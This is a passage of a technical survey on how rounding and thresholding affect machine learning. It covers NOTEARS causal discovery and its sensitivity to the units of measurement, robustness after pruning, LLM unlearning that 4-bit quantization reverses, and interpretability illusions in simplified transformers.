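The term W ∘ W squares every entry, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. The matrix exponential adds up routes of every length through the graph, and the trace keeps only those that return to their start. The function is therefore zero exactly when the graph has no loops. If A has an effect of 1 on B and B has an effect of 0.1 on A, the function is about 0.01.

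NOTEARS minimizes the squared error of predicting each variable from its causes while pushing h towards zero. It stops once h is below a tolerance such as 0.00000001, which in the two-variable example still allows a backward effect of about 0.0001. It then sets effects below a threshold to zero, which deletes their arrows and so can't create a loop. The remaining arrows keep their fractional strengths, so this step never rounds anything up, unlike rounding an item up from 0.6, which can exceed a budget.

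The threshold changes how well the graph fits the data. In one test with ten variables and only 20 samples, it raised the loss from 3.88 to 5.36. But the true graph had a loss of 5.11 on the same data, so most of the increase came from no longer fitting noise. With 1,000 samples, the loss rose only from 4.95 to 5.02.

Zheng and colleagues admit that their fixed threshold was not the best choice. *dotears* (2023) found that the exact value generally matters little, since even a low threshold removes most of the false arrows. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) warns that when neural networks represent the effects, several routes through a network can cancel each other out, so an arrow can have a large weight even though the cause has almost no influence.

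Recent methods still need this cleanup. In *Causal Discovery in Equal Variance Linear Gaussian DAGs via SURE-Tuned Ridge Regression* (2026), the soft graph typically has loops, and a search over thresholds removes them. *MARCEDES* (2026) repeatedly deletes the weakest arrow if any loops remain after thresholding. The final graph may therefore be loop-free because of the rounding rule rather than the optimization.

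### Arrows that depend on the units

Changing the units of measurement can reverse an arrow in a graph that appears to show causes. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) explains this with two variables. The loss for an arrow from X to Y is the variance of X plus the variance that remains in Y after predicting it from X. Suppose A causes B, B equals A plus noise, and A and the noise each have variance 1 when A is in centimeters.

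| Unit for A | Loss for A → B | Loss for B → A | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centimeters | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B |
| Millimeters | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A |

Switching to millimeters multiplies the variance of A by 100 and reverses the arrow, although A still causes B. The reversed graph has the lowest loss of any discrete graph on the millimeter data, so its discrete optimality gap is zero and rounding did not cause the error.

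Simulated data can hide this problem. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance tends to rise along a chain of causes. Reisach and colleagues measured how often this happens with a score called varsortability, where 1 means always and 0.5 is about what chance would give. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, which resembled the usual benchmarks, but 0.57 in a real dataset of protein measurements. When they rescaled the simulated variables to have equal variance, NOTEARS did far worse. On the original data, it performed about as well as a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it.

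Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute this explanation. They constructed a three-variable example in which variance rises along every causal path but a wrong graph has the lowest loss. Both NOTEARS and a search of every possible graph returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations. They argue instead that the squared error is guaranteed to favor the true graph only if the noise in each variable has nearly the same variance, and that rescaling the variables makes those variances unequal. In one of their simulated settings with 50 variables, the largest noise variance after rescaling was about 2,000 times the smallest.

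The two explanations differ on why NOTEARS fails after rescaling, but both imply that nobody should read its arrows as causes when the units are arbitrary. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) lists both explanations as possible. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proposes a loss whose best graph is the same in any units, although an optimizer may get stuck before finding it.

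Even when the scale is controlled, the shape of a randomly generated graph can also reveal the causal order, as Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) show in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*. A variable's relatives are all the variables that share an ancestor with it, counting each variable as one of its own ancestors. The number of relatives never falls along the causal order, and an algorithm can estimate it by counting correlations. In many common simulation settings, sorting by this number nearly recovers the order. In graphs from real applications, the same sorting ranged from no better than chance to almost perfect, so success on random graphs is weak evidence that a method will find real causes.

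### Robustness needs a margin

Accuracy doesn't measure a classifier's margin, the gap between its top two probabilities, but robustness depends on it. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) uses the condition that an answer can't change if altering the input moves every class's probability by less than half the margin. If the top two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the classifier can tolerate any shifts of less than 0.25. If rounding changes them to 0.5 and 0.4, its answer stays the same, but the condition only covers shifts of less than 0.05.

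He and Chen's method, C-SAM, learns masks that determine which weights to remove from an image classifier. During training, it adds noise to the soft masks and penalizes the resulting changes in the classifier's predictions. A separate consistency term compares the predictions under the soft masks with those under the rounded ones. After training the masks, C-SAM rounds them and fine-tunes the remaining weights.

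They tested the method on photographs of faces, removing half the weights. The robustness column gives the share of 100 test images for which the classifier was right and had at most a one in 1,000 chance of changing its answer when an image generator altered a feature such as the smile. The first two rows and the last two come from separate experiments.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Robustness (%) |
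|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.96 | 66 |
| Smallest weights removed | 82.47 | 54 |
| C-SAM | 82.72 | 74 |
| C-SAM without the consistency term | 83.37 | 67 |

The network without the smallest weights was only half a point less accurate than the unpruned one but 12 points less robust. Leaving out C-SAM's consistency term slightly raised accuracy and lowered robustness by 7 points, as one would expect if aligning the soft and hard masks protects robustness.

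That difference is only seven images, so chance may explain much of it. The table also compares separately trained networks, and the pruned C-SAM networks were fine-tuned after rounding, so it doesn't measure how much robustness a network loses when its masks are rounded. A pruned network can be more robust than an unpruned one. In a direct comparison with the same amount of training data, C-SAM reached 74% robustness and the unpruned network 66%.

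### Forgetting that rounding undoes

Unlearning trains a language model to lose specific knowledge, such as private information or a copyrighted book's text, while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that knowledge stays lost when the model's weights are rounded. Before rounding, models trained with unlearning methods that also protect usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After rounding to 4 bits per weight, they retained 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

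Rounding a model's weights doesn't produce a program or circuit for people to read, but it clearly shows that rounding can reverse one result of training while improving another score. With one unlearning method, 4-bit rounding raised the model's score from 34.2 to 47.7 on questions about news it should remember, which on its own would suggest that rounding had helped. But its score on news it should have forgotten also rose, from 28.9 to 50.1, compared with 33.1 for a model that had never trained on those articles.

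Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the weight changes, which these methods limit to avoid damaging the model. In their example, the largest weight in a group is 200, so the permitted values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both numbers round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to different values. A change smaller than the spacing can still survive if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a change of 3 would about 12% of the time at 4 bits. Their claim that a change must exceed the spacing to survive is therefore slightly too strong.

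Rounding by argmax can erase the effect of training in the same way. Suppose someone fine-tunes a relaxed logic network to make it fairer, and this lowers the largest gate weight in each neuron from 0.50 to 0.45 without changing which gate is largest. The rounded circuit would be the same as before fine-tuning, so only the relaxed network would be fairer.

To make the forgetting survive rounding, Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the model. This greatly reduced the recovery of memorized text, but the method was sensitive to its settings, and in one case the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the recovery after rounding to directions in which the loss curves sharply, similar to the curvature explanation for architecture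 search. Its method prepares the model for rounding during unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its models still reproduced little of the forgotten text after 4-bit rounding, but on one of its two datasets, their score on questions about the forgotten material rose by 9.4 points to 28.8.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Rounding can also change how a model handles new kinds of input, such as the longer sequences on which some extracted programs fail. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* tested this with two-layer transformers trained to match brackets. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The test sequences had familiar patterns with different bracket types, new patterns, or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect or nearly perfect on the familiar and new patterns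 and got about 75% right on deeper nesting.

The simplification most like rounding replaced the soft attention in the second layer with argmax, so that each position read only the highest-scoring earlier position. This seemed safe because such models already put almost all their attention on the most recent unclosed bracket. The hard version behaved like the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In some of those cases, the original scored the right bracket highest but also put too much attention on others, and argmax removed that extra attention.

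The hard version produced by argmax therefore handles deep nesting better than the original, so a person who studied it to understand the original would overestimate the original's ability.

Other simplifications made the original model look less capable than it was. The researchers compressed the numbers that determine attention to four dimensions, which they chose using a sample of training sequences. The compressed and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but they diverged considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. The compression had apparently discarded details that the original needed only for new patterns. Choosing the dimensions from a wider range of inputs might reduce the problem.

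A second experiment used larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The researchers compressed one attention head at a time and measured how often the compressed model agreed with the original, counting only characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower in languages the models had not seen, such as JavaScript and Go, than in Java, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head that seems to copy earlier text, agreement on those names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. The difference was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text. Rounding usually simplifies all the parts of a circuit at once, which might cause larger differences than changing one head.
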